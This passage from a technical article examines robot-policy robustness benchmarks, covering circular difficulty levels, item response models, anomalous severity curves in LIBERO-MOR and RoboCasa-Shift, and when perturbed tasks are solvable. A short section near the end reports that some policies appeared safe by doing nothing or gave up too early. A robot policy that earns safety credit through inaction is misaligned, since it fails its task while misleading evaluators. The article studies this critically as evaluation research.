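| 4 | 1 | about 63 |
| 3 | 2 | 250 |
| 2 | 3 | 375 |
| 1 | 4 | 250 |
| 0 | 5 | about 63 |

Across the five levels, the four models' average success falls from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. This decline follows entirely from the sorting rule, so it doesn't show that the benchmark is well graded. If the same models tried all the variants again, they would solve about half at every level.

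A plot of the reference policies' success by level is circular in the same way if it uses the results that set the levels. Fei and colleagues plot success by level for all ten of their models, including the four reference policies. The other six are better evidence, though four of them are related to OpenVLA-OFT. Only NORA and WorldVLA come from outside the reference policies' families.

Filtering on results has a similar side effect. Suppose the designer of the coin-flip benchmark removes every variant that three or four models solved. About 688 variants remain, and the four models' success rate on them is 36%, because the filter removes more of their lucky successes than their unlucky failures. A fifth model with the same ability, tested later, would score about 50% and appear 14 points more robust.

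It's hard to tell how large the filtering effect was in LIBERO-Plus. When Li and colleagues re-ran three of the original study's models, total scores rose by 0.8 to 3.6 points, as we'd expect from filtering. But the models' scores on sensor noise fell by 2 to 9 points, which filtering can't explain. Differences in software or in the benchmark's files probably contributed.

Real policies are also less random than coin flips. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) treats the randomness of a π0 policy on a real arm as negligible because the policy behaved consistently across repeats of the same setup. In simulation, Bukhari and colleagues ran identical model files on three types of graphics processor, and the outcomes agreed in 90% to 99% of episodes.

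The best evidence on LIBERO-Plus itself comes from runs of two of its reference policies on half of the variants. Each policy would have scored 100% at level 1 and 0% at level 5 if the original outcomes had repeated exactly, and about the same at both levels if the levels reflected only chance.

| Reference policy | Level 1, new run | Level 5, new run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.1% | 37.1% | 55 points |
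| UniVLA | 79.6% | 25.6% | 54 points |

Both models fall about halfway between the two extremes. The levels do reflect difficulty, but roughly half of the original 100-point spread disappeared on a second run. Chance may not explain all of the loss, because the model versions, software or seeds may have differed from those in the original grading. On the second run, OpenVLA-OFT solved more than a third of the variants that its own recorded failures had helped place at level 5.

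### More trials, fresh runs and outside policies

More trials per variant reduce the noise but require more episodes. Suppose the designer of the coin-flip benchmark pools the four models' trials and sorts variants into five levels, each covering an equal band of success rates. All 1,000 variants belong in the middle level, 40% to 60%. The table shows how many would land there, and how many episodes the same scheme would require for the 10,030 variants of LIBERO-Plus.

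| Trials per model | Variants in the middle band | Episodes for LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 40,120 |
| 5 | 74% | 200,600 |
| 25 | 96% | 1,003,000 |

ManiLadder tests each task's policy at eight points during its training, with 50 episodes each time, which comes to 44,800 episodes for 112 tasks. When Gao and colleagues collected new demonstrations, retrained the policies and tested them again under three different seeds, an average of 96.4% of the tasks kept their level. The levels are therefore fairly stable, but they cover only about a ninetieth as many items as LIBERO-Plus, which uses a similar number of episodes to run one trial per model on each item.

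Their procedure has its own bias because it scores each task by the best of the eight results. If the errors were independent, a policy with a constant true success rate of 20% would have an expected best result of about 28%, enough to move the task from level 3 to level 2. This makes tasks look easier for the policy than they are, and a rerun with the same rule can't reveal the bias because it repeats it.

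The designer also has to vary the starting state between trials to grade the camera angle rather than one particular episode. If a policy is nearly deterministic and the simulator restores the same state with the same seed, all 25 repeats will give the same result. That result may be due to the starting state, since a bowl two centimetres further left might have turned four failures into four successes with the same camera angle.

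Running fresh episodes takes less work. The designer sorts the variants with one set of episodes and reports results by level from another. This prevents the sorting rule from producing a slope by itself, though it doesn't correct the level of a misplaced variant. In the coin-flip benchmark, the new results would be flat at about 50%, and the designer would know that the levels didn't reflect any difference in difficulty.

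Policies that were not used for grading are a stricter test, because they also show whether the levels apply beyond the original four policies. In *SimpleMemVLA*, success drops by 34 points from level 1 to level 5. The order therefore holds for an outside policy, but the spread is only about a third of what the sorting rule gives the reference policies. Designers could also replace the reference policies every year or so, but then level 4 would not mean the same thing from one edition to the next.

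### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Item response models, which psychologists developed for examinations, address this last problem. They estimate how difficult each question is and how able each candidate is from the same table of right and wrong answers. For a robot benchmark, the variants are the questions and the policies are the candidates. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each policy an ability θ and each variant a difficulty b:

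probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The policy succeeds in half of trials when its ability equals the difficulty, in 88% when its ability is two units higher, and in 12% when its ability is two units lower. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

Fitting a Rasch model to LIBERO-Plus's own data would change little. When the same four policies each try every variant once, the Rasch estimate of a variant's difficulty depends only on how many of them solved it, so the model would return the same five groups in the same order. Without extra assumptions, it would also give no finite estimate for the variants at levels 1 and 5, since four failures out of four, for example, are compatible with any difficulty, however high.

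*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of software-security tasks for AI agents, illustrates both points. Every agent tried each of the 250 tasks four times, so the fitted abilities followed the ordinary success rates. The model added a common scale for agents and tasks, with a measure of uncertainty. On that scale, 66 tasks were above the strongest agent's ability, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78. The plot of the tasks separately marks those that every agent solved on every try or that no agent ever solved.

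The model helps most when different policies try different variants, because it gives more credit for solving a variant that defeated strong policies than for solving one that only weak policies have attempted. A designer could retire UniVLA, add π0.5, and keep old and new results on one scale, as long as enough variants or policies overlap. The variants now grouped at level 5 would then spread out as stronger policies solved some of them.

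The two-parameter version adds a discrimination value for each item, which controls how sharply success rises with ability. A negative value means that stronger policies fail more often than weaker ones, so the item is usually worth checking. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a system for building tests of spatial and embodied reasoning, fits this model to the answers of 11 AI models on six benchmarks. It flags items that show signs of such a reversal so that their answer, scoring and wording can be reviewed, but it doesn't change the score. In a perturbed robot task, the equivalent problem might be a faulty success checker.

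*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which applies the Rasch model to AI agents, notes that the fitted difficulty may also reflect other properties of a task, including whether it is feasible at all. An impossible variant would then get a very high difficulty value. A single difficulty value also can't represent the reversal between camera changes and rewordings described above. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) handles such cases by giving every model and item a position in a shared space, so that the distance between them affects the chance of success. This requires estimating several more numbers per variant, and four policies provide very little data for that.

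Once the difficulties are known, evaluators can use them to test a policy in fewer trials. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that an item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the model being tested. In the Rasch model, the information from one trial is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A trial on a variant that the policy solves half the time therefore gives about five times as much information about the policy's ability as a trial on one that it solves 95% of the time.

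In robotics, *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) uses a related idea. It learns a numerical description of each task and each policy, predicts how untested pairs will perform, and uses the predictions to choose the next experiment. But neither this work nor *Embodied-BenchForge* fits an item response model to perturbed manipulation tasks. Most of the necessary data may already exist. *SimpleMemVLA* lists total LIBERO-Plus scores for 14 policies. If the policies' developers released the outcome for every variant, other researchers could fit such a model without running new episodes.

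## When a higher severity level does not lower success

Designers who fix severity levels in advance are predicting that success will fall from each level to the next. RoboCasa-Shift and LIBERO-MOR both report success by level, and in both, success sometimes does not fall at a higher level. Most of these exceptions are small enough to be chance. One in LIBERO-MOR is much too large to be chance, and closer analysis suggests that something other than the perturbations lowered many of that benchmark's scores.

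### Four factors in RoboCasa-Shift

Wang and colleagues ran GR00T N1.5 from 20 starting scenes in each of their four tasks, so every level of every factor has 80 pairs of clean and perturbed episodes. The policy completed 59 of the 80 clean episodes, or 73.8%. The table gives the drop from that rate in percentage points, with the number of clean successes that became failures ("lost") and clean failures that became successes ("gained") in brackets.

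| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 18.8 (22 lost, 7 gained) | 51.3 (44 lost, 3 gained) | 73.8 (59 lost, 0 gained) |
| Robot base | 7.5 (14 lost, 8 gained) | 15.0 (19 lost, 7 gained) | 26.3 (24 lost, 3 gained) |
| Camera turn | 0.0 (4 lost, 4 gained) | 18.8 (21 lost, 6 gained) | 13.8 (18 lost, 7 gained) |
| Light | 1.3 (7 lost, 6 gained) | −2.5 (5 lost, 7 gained) | 2.5 (10 lost, 8 gained) |

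Success falls as severity rises for blur and base position, as predicted. Stronger blur also makes the policy fail earlier. Wang and colleagues track milestones within each task, such as turning on the tap, and the share of lost episodes that end before the first milestone rises from 36% to 59% to 100% as blur increases. But the camera perturbation lowers success less at level 3 than at level 2, and dimming the light has almost no net effect.

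The drop in success rate is the number of episodes that changed from success to failure, minus the number that changed from failure to success, divided by the total of 80. At the mildest camera level, four episodes changed in each direction, so the drop is zero even though one episode in ten ended differently. These tasks can run for more than a thousand steps, and shifting the image by a few pixels can slightly alter an early grasp and lead to a different ending, so the four new successes don't mean that turning the camera helped the robot.

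A mild perturbation therefore acts partly like a new attempt at the same episode. If every perturbed run were an independent attempt with the same 73.8% chance of success, the outcome would differ in about 31 of the 80 pairs, with roughly as many successes lost as gained. A perturbation that makes the task harder causes more losses than gains, as at the second camera level, where 21 successes were lost and 6 gained.

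The darkest light changed 18 outcomes, more than twice as many as the mildest camera turn. The light therefore does affect GR00T N1.5, but it doesn't consistently raise or lower success. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect on success, since the 95% confidence interval for the darkest light runs from a gain of 7.5 points to a loss of 12.5.

Results also differ between tasks, which the four-task averages don't show. As severity increases, moving the base lowers success by 25, 40 and 55 percentage points on the sink-rinsing task, but by 5, 20 and 5 on the pan-soaking task. With 20 pairs per task, one episode is worth 5 points, so the pan-soaking drops are net losses of one, four and one episodes.

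### π0.5's curves in LIBERO-MOR

Chen and colleagues tested seven policies, with 200 episodes at each severity level (five for each of 40 tasks), so one episode changes the success rate by half a percentage point. The table shows results for π0.5 under six of the 22 perturbations. Without perturbation, π0.5 completed 97% of its episodes.

| Perturbation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
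| Motion blur | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Covering part of the image | 62.0% | 45.0% | 21.5% |
| Delayed commands | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| Brightness | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Missing position readings | 69.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Extra objects (1, 3, 5) | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

The first three curves fall as intended. Delay is the most consistent factor in the benchmark, since all seven policies do worse each time it increases. The next two curves are flat. The last one rises by 17.5 points, so π0.5 appears to do much better with five irrelevant objects on the table than with one.

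For five of the policies (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, TBD-VLA and GR00T N1.7), 39 of the 110 curves rise at some step. This is weak evidence against the ordering of the levels. If a perturbation had no effect, the three results would fall in random order, and about four curves in five would rise at least once. Around 50 such curves would therefore be enough to produce 39 with a rise.

### Which rises are too large for chance

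The size of a rise in success helps show whether it could be sampling error. Near a success rate of 75%, the standard error for 200 episodes is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 4.3 points if the errors are independent. Apart from the extra-object curves, the largest rise between neighbouring levels among the five policies is 6.5 points, for TBD-VLA when the shadows deepen. That is 1.4 standard errors, which would not be surprising by chance among so many comparisons.

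The increase for π0.5 with extra objects is almost five standard errors. Six of the seven policies do better with five extra objects than with one, including TBD-VLA and GR00T N1.7, which each gain 9.5 points.

A paired test would be more precise because the episodes share starting states, but it requires knowing how many episodes changed from success to failure, and how many from failure to success, between two levels. Wang and colleagues publish these counts only for comparisons with the clean runs, and Chen and colleagues publish only the success rate at each level. Jiang and colleagues faced the same problem when they audited claimed improvements on robot benchmarks. They derived a threshold below which a gap could not be statistically significant under any pairing of the outcomes, and a higher one above which it would be significant under every pairing.

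A simpler version of their reasoning works here. It counts only the pairs that changed and calculates how often fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly.

- **RoboCasa-Shift's camera, level 2 to level 3.** Successes rise from 44 to 48. The most favourable pairing has four gains and no losses, and four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight. No pairing can make this reversal significant at the usual 5% level.
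- **π0.5, one extra object to five.** Successes rise from 151 to 186. In the least favourable pairing, all 14 failures at level 3 had been successes at level 1, which means 14 losses and 49 gains. Coin flips would be that lopsided less than once in 10,000 tries.
- **π0.5, one extra object to three.** Successes rise from 151 to 164. This could be 13 gains and no losses, which would be highly significant, or 49 gains and 36 losses, which would not. The published rates can't settle it.

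Increasing the camera angle in RoboCasa-Shift may still be harmless beyond a certain point, but these results don't show it. More episodes would help. At success rates near 75%, a designer would need about 600 unpaired episodes per level for a 5-point difference between levels to equal two standard errors.

### When the setting does not track difficulty

Chen and colleagues treat the reversals as observations about the policies, not as evidence that the levels are in the wrong order. They suggest that the causes may be random variation, interactions with particular tasks, and accidental benefits during an episode. Flat or rising curves can have several other causes in a benchmark.

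Raising the severity level may not lower success if the policy hardly uses the perturbed input. At the strongest level of missing position readings, the policy receives none. π0.5 still succeeds in 70.5% of episodes and GR00T N1.7 in 64.5%, slightly more than when only a tenth of the readings were missing. TBD-VLA's success rate falls from 68% to 39.5% to 0.5% across the three levels. The levels therefore get harder for TBD-VLA but are about equally hard for the other two policies.

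A higher severity level can also change the scene in ways that the level doesn't measure. Five extra objects may be further from the target than a single one would be, and an object beside the bowl might stop it from sliding away. Such effects could account for a few points, especially if each level uses new object positions. They are less likely to explain a 17.5-point gain in one policy and smaller gains in five others.

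When success is already near zero, a higher severity level can barely lower it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 0.5%, 0.5% and 0% of episodes when the instruction contains one, two or three distracting clauses. It fails almost every episode with just one clause, so the other two levels add no information. UniVLA succeeds in 4%, 0.5% and 1% of episodes as motion blur increases, and the rise from 0.5% to 1% is a single episode.

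A ceiling has a similar effect at the other end of the scale. If something unrelated to the perturbation keeps a policy's success rate from exceeding about 76%, a harmless perturbation and a slightly harmful one can produce similar results. π0.5's results seem to have such a ceiling.

### Twenty points lost at the mildest level

π0.5 succeeds at most 76% of the time at level 1 of any perturbation, 21 points below its clean rate. Even almost imperceptible changes lower its success rate. The rate falls to 74.5% under JPEG compression at quality 90, which most people could not distinguish from the original image, and to 74% when the light intensity changes by 0.1.

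This is especially hard to attribute to the perturbations when the instructions are reworded. If about a third of the level 1 paraphrases are identical to the original instruction, as estimated earlier, π0.5 should complete about 97% of those episodes. Its reported average of 71% would then mean that it completes only about 58% of the episodes with a changed instruction. Yet it completes 68.5% at level 3, where almost every instruction has changed much more.

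A loss this uniform suggests a cause common to the perturbed runs but absent from the clean ones. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Chen and colleagues don't report such a cause.

The clean result is normal for π0.5, which averages 96.9% over the same four suites in *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026). This matters because all 66 settings are compared with the same 200 clean runs, so an unusually lucky set of clean runs would make every perturbation look harmful. An unlucky choice of starting states is also a poor explanation, since π0.5's success rate changed by only 0.14 points when Jiang and colleagues drew new starting states for LIBERO and ran 10,000 episodes.

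The step limit in the paper's protocol is a better candidate. Chen and colleagues state that every episode has a limit of 220 steps, which is the usual limit for the Spatial suite alone. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) allows 220 steps for Spatial, 280 for Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long. *PREM* (2026), which introduces a policy with a memory, uses the same four limits, even when it moves the objects. *WorldFailBench* (2026) also uses a 520-step limit for π0.5 on the Long suite.

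Most Long tasks take more than 220 steps. *Foresight* (2026), which develops a method for detecting robot failures, lists each task's average episode length for OpenVLA and π0-fast. With both policies, nine of the ten tasks average more than 240 steps, and the other, putting a book in a desk organiser, averages less than 220. The averages appear to cover only successful episodes, since failures would usually last until the step limit.

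If a 220-step limit made nine of the 40 tasks impossible and affected nothing else, policies could still complete the other 31, or 77.5%. The table compares 31/40 of each policy's clean success rate with that policy's best score at level 1. It leaves out the results for extra objects because they are unusual.

| Policy | Clean | Clean × 31/40 | Best level 1 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
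| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 73.6% | 68.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 61.2% | 57.0% |

The agreement is close for such a crude estimate. Some fast episodes of the nine tasks would finish in time and raise the scores, while some slow episodes in the Object and Goal suites would run out of time and lower them. Even Liu and colleagues' human demonstrations last up to 254 steps in the Object suite and 270 in the Goal suite.

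But the clean runs can't have had the same limit. π0.5 failed in only six of its 200 clean episodes, so it must have completed at least 44 of the 50 in the Long suite. The clean runs probably used longer limits than most of the perturbed ones, contrary to the paper's description.

The strange result is then the 75.5% with one extra object. π0.5's 93% with five objects is only 4 points below its clean rate, a plausible drop for some added clutter. At 93%, the policy must have completed at least 36 of the 50 Long episodes, which a 220-step limit would hardly allow. Some of the extra-object episodes may have run with the longer limits, but this is a guess, since it is unclear why the limit would depend on the number of objects.

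Results from LIBERO-Plus also suggest that the level 1 losses are too large to come from the perturbations alone. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT solved 85.8% of variants with altered lighting. In LIBERO-MOR, the same kind of policy drops to 68.5% success at the mildest brightness change.

Success rates for each suite would test whether the time limit is responsible. If it is, most of the level 1 failures should be in the Long suite, and many should end at exactly 220 steps. If the perturbation code instead damages the images or commands, the failures should be spread more evenly across the suites. Chen and colleagues say they will release the code and episode-level results, which would answer the question.

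If a shared cause explains the level 1 loss, it accounts for about 21 of the 34 points that π0.5 loses on average across the benchmark. Comparisons between levels are more reliable, because a constant loss affects every level equally. The fall under motion blur from 65% to 0.5% is far too large to be an artefact of this kind. Comparisons between policies are less reliable, because a short limit penalises slow policies more than fast ones.

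### What a usable scale needs

The mildest level should produce results close to the clean rate, so that it shows where success starts to fall and also checks the evaluation itself. RoboCasa-Shift's smallest camera turn is a good example, with no net loss. Designers can also run a perturbation of zero strength, for example by passing the images through the camera code with a turn of zero degrees. Any drop must then come from the code, the time limit or some other difference between the two sets of runs. In LIBERO-MOR, 200 such episodes per policy would probably have exposed the problem.

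In the middle of the scale, success should fall in steps that are large compared with the sampling error. RoboCasa-Shift's base position comes close, with losses of 7.5, 15 and 26 points, although 80 pairs are too few to separate neighbouring levels with confidence. It's difficult to choose levels that produce such steps without looking at policy results, and freezing the levels in advance is meant to prevent designers from doing that. A designer can avoid this problem by calibrating the levels on one or two policies, freezing the levels, and reporting results only for other policies.

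The highest severity level should be hard, but at least one controller must have completed it. Under the strongest motion blur, TBD-VLA succeeds in 64.5% of episodes, so most of these variants are solvable. π0.5's single success in 200 episodes at the same level therefore reflects a weakness of π0.5 rather than too little information in the images. RoboCasa-Shift has no comparable evidence that its strongest blur is solvable, because the only policy tested failed in all 80 episodes.

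## What it means for a perturbed task to be solvable

A planner that reads every object's position from the simulator doesn't use the images, so it would probably complete many of the episodes that GR00T N1.5 failed under RoboCasa-Shift's strongest blur. Its success would prove that the robot can carry out the motion, but not that any controller could work out that motion from the blurred images. Whether a variant is solvable therefore depends on which controllers the designer allows.

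### The best that any controller could do

A variant is solvable if some controller can complete it with a specified robot, information, time limit and success checker. Changing any of these can change whether it is solvable. For example, a longer arm might reach a bowl that a shorter one can't, a second camera might show it, ten more seconds might be enough to fetch it, and a looser checker might accept it on the edge of a drawer.

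Solvability can also be a number:

p* = the highest probability, over all allowed controllers, that the checker accepts within the time limit

An allowed controller is any rule that turns the permitted information into commands that this robot can execute. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (2022) derives upper limits on the expected reward that any policy can earn with a given sensor in a fixed number of steps. If the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, these are upper limits on the success probability.

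If one allowed controller reliably succeeds in 40% of episodes, then p*, the best success rate any allowed controller can achieve, is at least 40%. Failures set no upper limit, because an untried controller might do better. Allowing controllers more information can raise p* but never lower it. If no controller can complete a variant even with the true object positions, no camera-based policy can either, but a variant that can be completed with the true positions may still be impossible for a camera-based policy.

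The designer must fix the controller before drawing the starting state. Otherwise, the controller could replay a motion recorded for that exact state, and p* would be close to 1 even if the images were all black. Suppose the controller is fixed first, the bowl can start anywhere in a square five centimetres across, and a grasp works if it is within one centimetre of the bowl's position in each direction. A blind controller that always aims at the centre of the square succeeds in 2² / 5² = 16% of episodes. If the grasp tolerates two centimetres, the same controller succeeds in 64%.

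The designer must also decide how high p* must be. Requiring only that p* exceed zero is too weak, because a task that can be solved only by a lucky guess would qualify. If a variant leaves two equally likely targets, p* is 50%, and a policy that scores 50% has no room to improve, so it would be misleading to describe its result as a large loss of robustness.

### Whether the robot can make the motion in time

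Some tasks are physically impossible for any controller. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of putting a keyboard inside a cup.

Other physical limits are harder to see. At its highest level, LIBERO-MOR multiplies an object's mass and friction by factors between 0.5 and 2. To hold an object from the sides, two fingers must each press with at least the object's weight divided by twice the friction coefficient. If the mass doubles and the friction halves, the required force quadruples, and a gripper too weak to supply it would drop the object whatever the policy does. This probably happens rarely in LIBERO-MOR, since π0.5 succeeds in 71% of episodes at this level and 66.5% at the mildest level.

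The time limit also varies between evaluations of the same tasks. For the Long suite, *ELMO* (2026) allows 520 steps, or 26 seconds, and *MiniWAM* (2026) allows 700, or 35 seconds. For the short tasks of the Spatial suite, *PREM* allows 220 steps, *ELMO* 280 and *MiniWAM* 400.

Perturbing the commands uses up some of this time. LIBERO-MOR's strongest dropout setting replaces a fifth of the commands with no movement. A motion that needs 180 working commands then takes 225 steps on average, which exceeds a limit of 220 steps but fits within a limit of 280. A controller that can move faster might still finish within 220.

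The effect of a delay depends more on the controller. If every command takes effect five steps late, a controller that accounts for this can plan ahead and finish about five steps later than usual. A controller that waits for the result of each movement loses five steps every time, so with 20 such pauses, a 150-step task takes 250. A reactive controller can therefore run out of time on a variant that a predictive one can solve. Under the five-step delay, TBD-VLA completes 42.5% of LIBERO-MOR's episodes, so many of these variants are solvable.

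### Whether the information determines the motion

A planner with true object positions has privileged information, meaning information that the tested policy cannot get. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows why the policy may not be able to match the planner's success. In the paper's example, an expert knows which of several doors hides a reward and opens that door immediately. A learner that copies the expert without this knowledge can end up choosing a door at random.

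*Racing the Clock* (2026), which trains robots to search for objects, varies the information given to its planner. One planner is given the objects' locations, while another has to search room by room without them. A benchmark designer could similarly restrict a planner to the information in the perturbed images, so that under total blur it would have no more information than the policy.

The controller has insufficient information if two starting states look the same to it but require different motions. Under total blur, for example, a bowl on the left and a bowl on the right produce the same image. But the robot can gather information as it moves. If a mask hides the bowl from the fixed camera only, the robot may still find it with its wrist camera. The search takes time, so a variant may provide enough information under a 400-step limit but not under a 220-step one.

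### When the instruction stops identifying the target

In LIBERO-MOR's ambiguity perturbation, Chen and colleagues remove each attribute and relation from the instruction with a probability of 0.25, 0.6 or 0.92, depending on the level. The goal and the checker stay the same.

In the Spatial suite, a perturbation might shorten an instruction to move "the black bowl next to the ramekin" to the plate so that it mentions only "the bowl". *DIVA* (2026) explains that the scene can contain two bowls that differ only in position, so the short instruction fits both. If the perturbation removes "next to the ramekin" with probability 0.92, a controller that has never seen the suite would, on average, choose correctly in 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5 = 54% of episodes.

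The effect on the Goal suite depends on whether destinations count as relations. If they do, the instructions to put the bowl on the plate, on the stove and on top of the cabinet all become "put the bowl". The two wine bottle instructions also become identical. "Turn on the stove" has nothing to remove, so it produces a trivial variant. Removing every attribute and relation leaves seven distinct instructions for ten goals, so even a controller that knows all ten goals can complete at most 70% of the tasks on average. With a removal probability of 0.92, the maximum is about 72%. If "relation" covers only phrases that locate an object, the destinations remain and the controller can still identify every goal.

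A policy may not need the instruction if it has learned which task goes with which scene. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested this by replacing LIBERO instructions with gibberish or removing them. The table shows the resulting success rates.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT trained on that suite | OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
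| Goal | 10–13% | 10% | 7–12% |
| Spatial | 61–64% | 82–86% | 76–79% |
| Object | 97–100% | 100% | 62–72% |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene. Without a readable instruction, the policies usually carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeded when that was the right one. In the Object suite, each target comes with its own set of other groceries, so the layout reveals the task. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found a similar pattern. Without instructions, its policy's success fell from 95.8% to 9.2% on the Goal suite and by at most 11.2 points on the other suites.

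However, the layout shows which task to do only to a policy that has learned these pairings. A person who sees the groceries for the first time cannot tell which one to put in the basket. The definition of solvability therefore has to specify whether the permitted information includes regularities in the training data. If it does, many ambiguous variants are solvable, but policies can solve them by using the shortcuts that robustness benchmarks are meant to expose.

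LIBERO-MOR's own results don't show how much the missing words matter. If the removals are independent, an instruction with one attribute and one relation stays intact in 56% of episodes at level 1 and in fewer than 1% at level 3. Yet success hardly changes across the three levels, at 60.5%, 64% and 64% for π0.5 and 38%, 40% and 38.5% for TBD-VLA. The results could be flat because the models rely on the scene, but that wouldn't explain why TBD-VLA does so badly at level 1, where its score is 14 points below its result for any other perturbation. It may do badly because the code changes most instructions even at level 1, which could be checked by reading the rewritten instructions.

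### Whether the checker still matches the instruction

A robot can do what the instruction asks and still fail because the success checker tests for something else. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, looked for such mismatches in 142 tasks from three benchmarks. They used a language model to compare each instruction with the checker's code, then built the suspected cases in simulation and ran the original checker on them. They confirmed 61 defects in 49 of the tasks.

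In 40 of these defects, the checker accepts an unfinished task. One checker requires an object to be within three centimetres of a stand horizontally and the grippers to be commanded to open. It accepted a computer mouse that the gripper was still holding 21 centimetres above the stand. In the other 21 defects, the checker rejects a finished task. For example, one instruction asks the robot to pick up two bottles, one with each arm, but the checker also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table.

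Defects of the first kind can make an impossible variant look solvable, and defects of the second kind can make an easy one look impossible. When Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and rescored existing episodes, the verdict changed in up to 9.1% of a policy's episodes.

A perturbation can create a mismatch between the instruction and the checker even when the checker was correct for the original task. If the instruction no longer specifies which bowl to move, a policy that puts the other bowl on the plate has followed the instruction it received, but LIBERO-MOR's unchanged checker rejects the result. Keeping the checker fixed makes sense for blur or a faithful paraphrase because the intended outcome is the same. For an ambiguous instruction, the designer could accept either bowl, but the test would then measure whether the policy can move a bowl rather than whether it chooses the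 intended one.

Xie and Alanwar checked the goals of all the tasks in a suite, not only the instructed one. When they gave π0.5 another task's instruction in the Object suite, it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. Checking only the instructed task would have grouped the last two outcomes together as a 72% failure rate.

### What each kind of perturbation puts at risk

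*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) presents ★-Gen, a taxonomy that is useful for deciding what to check. It classifies a perturbation as visual if the perturbation changes the initial images, semantic if it changes the instruction, and behavioural if it changes what an expert would do. A perturbation can belong to more than one category, and there are 22 narrower types. The table applies the taxonomy to the task "put carrot on plate", and the last column gives the requirement that each change is most likely to break.

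| Category | Example | Main risk to solvability |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Blur or a new camera position | The images no longer show enough |
| Semantic | "Put the orange object on the plate" | The words no longer identify one target |
| Behavioural | A heavier carrot that looks the same | The gripper cannot hold it |
| Visual and behavioural | A carrot in a new position | The arm cannot reach it in time |
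| Semantic and behavioural | "Put carrot in sink" | The checker still expects the plate |

If a change is purely visual, a motion that completed the clean task still works from the same starting state, so the designer mainly needs to check that the robot still has the information it needs. If a change is behavioural, success on the clean task doesn't guarantee that the changed task is physically possible. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov et al., 2025) applied 14 of the ★-Gen types and a separate lighting change to three VLA models in simulation. Unfamiliar objects and new object positions had the largest effects, and both require different behaviour, so these results most need evidence that the changed task is physically possible.

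Some changes are hard to classify. An extra object on the table is a visual change if it only alters the image, but also a behavioural one if the arm has to move around it. Total blur is harder still to classify. ★-Gen defines an expert as a policy that succeeds using its observations, so if no policy can succeed from the blurred images, the designer has no expert actions to compare.

### Whether to keep undecidable variants

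Some designers deliberately include instructions that the robot can't or shouldn't carry out. Yeke and colleagues wrote 6,069 of them for 1,250 images of real scenes. Some refer to a missing object, some could refer to several objects, and others ask for something physically impossible. The correct response is to hold back or ask for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the models they tested without special prompting, did so for 39.0% of the instructions. People give robots unclear instructions, and a benchmark with only clear ones would miss this weakness. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) applies a similar test to a policy that controls a robot arm, by removing the bottle of salad dressing that the instruction names.

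Other designers exclude tasks without a demonstrated solution. RoboTwin 2.0, one of the benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited, keeps a test scene only if a scripted expert passes it. This makes a success rate easier to interpret. When a policy cannot tell which of two possible targets is correct, it scores about 50% by guessing and zero by stopping, so the success rate rewards guessing. It can also reward inaction when the goal condition holds from the start, such as when the instruction is to turn off a monitor that is already off.

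Excluding undecidable variants is the better choice for a benchmark like LIBERO, whose policies can only output movements and cannot ask questions. These variants are still worth testing separately, with a score for the right response, but that score also needs safeguards. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored safety separately from task success and found that policies without training on its tasks appeared safe in 78–83% of episodes. Much of this apparent safety came from doing nothing, and 30–54% of the episodes in which the policies engaged with the task contained a safety violation.

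For each instruction that conflicts with the scene, *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) includes a consistent version that starts from the same state. It counts a refusal only if the policy can complete the consistent task and holds back from the conflicting one. Without the solvable task in each pair, a policy that never moved would get a perfect score. *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation benchmark in which some targets don't exist, reports that just adding a "not found" action can make a robot give up too early.

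## Automatic checks and human inspection

The most direct way to find unsolvable variants and exclude them is to try to complete every variant. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a test of common sense in robot manipulation, kept only scenes that a planner had solved. But many faults are already present in the starting scene, and a program can find them with little computation before the robot moves.

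*LIBERO-Pro2.0* lists constraints for each of its 42 perturbations. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that fills household scenes with clutter. The table lists six basic checks in the order a generator would run them and shows how each benchmark documents them.

| Check | *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | RoboPRO |
|---|---|---|
| Objects come to rest | Not listed | Not described |
| Objects don't overlap | Clutter must not interpenetrate | Obstacles at least 5 cm apart |
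| The arm can reach the target | Required for changes of geometry or state | Not described |
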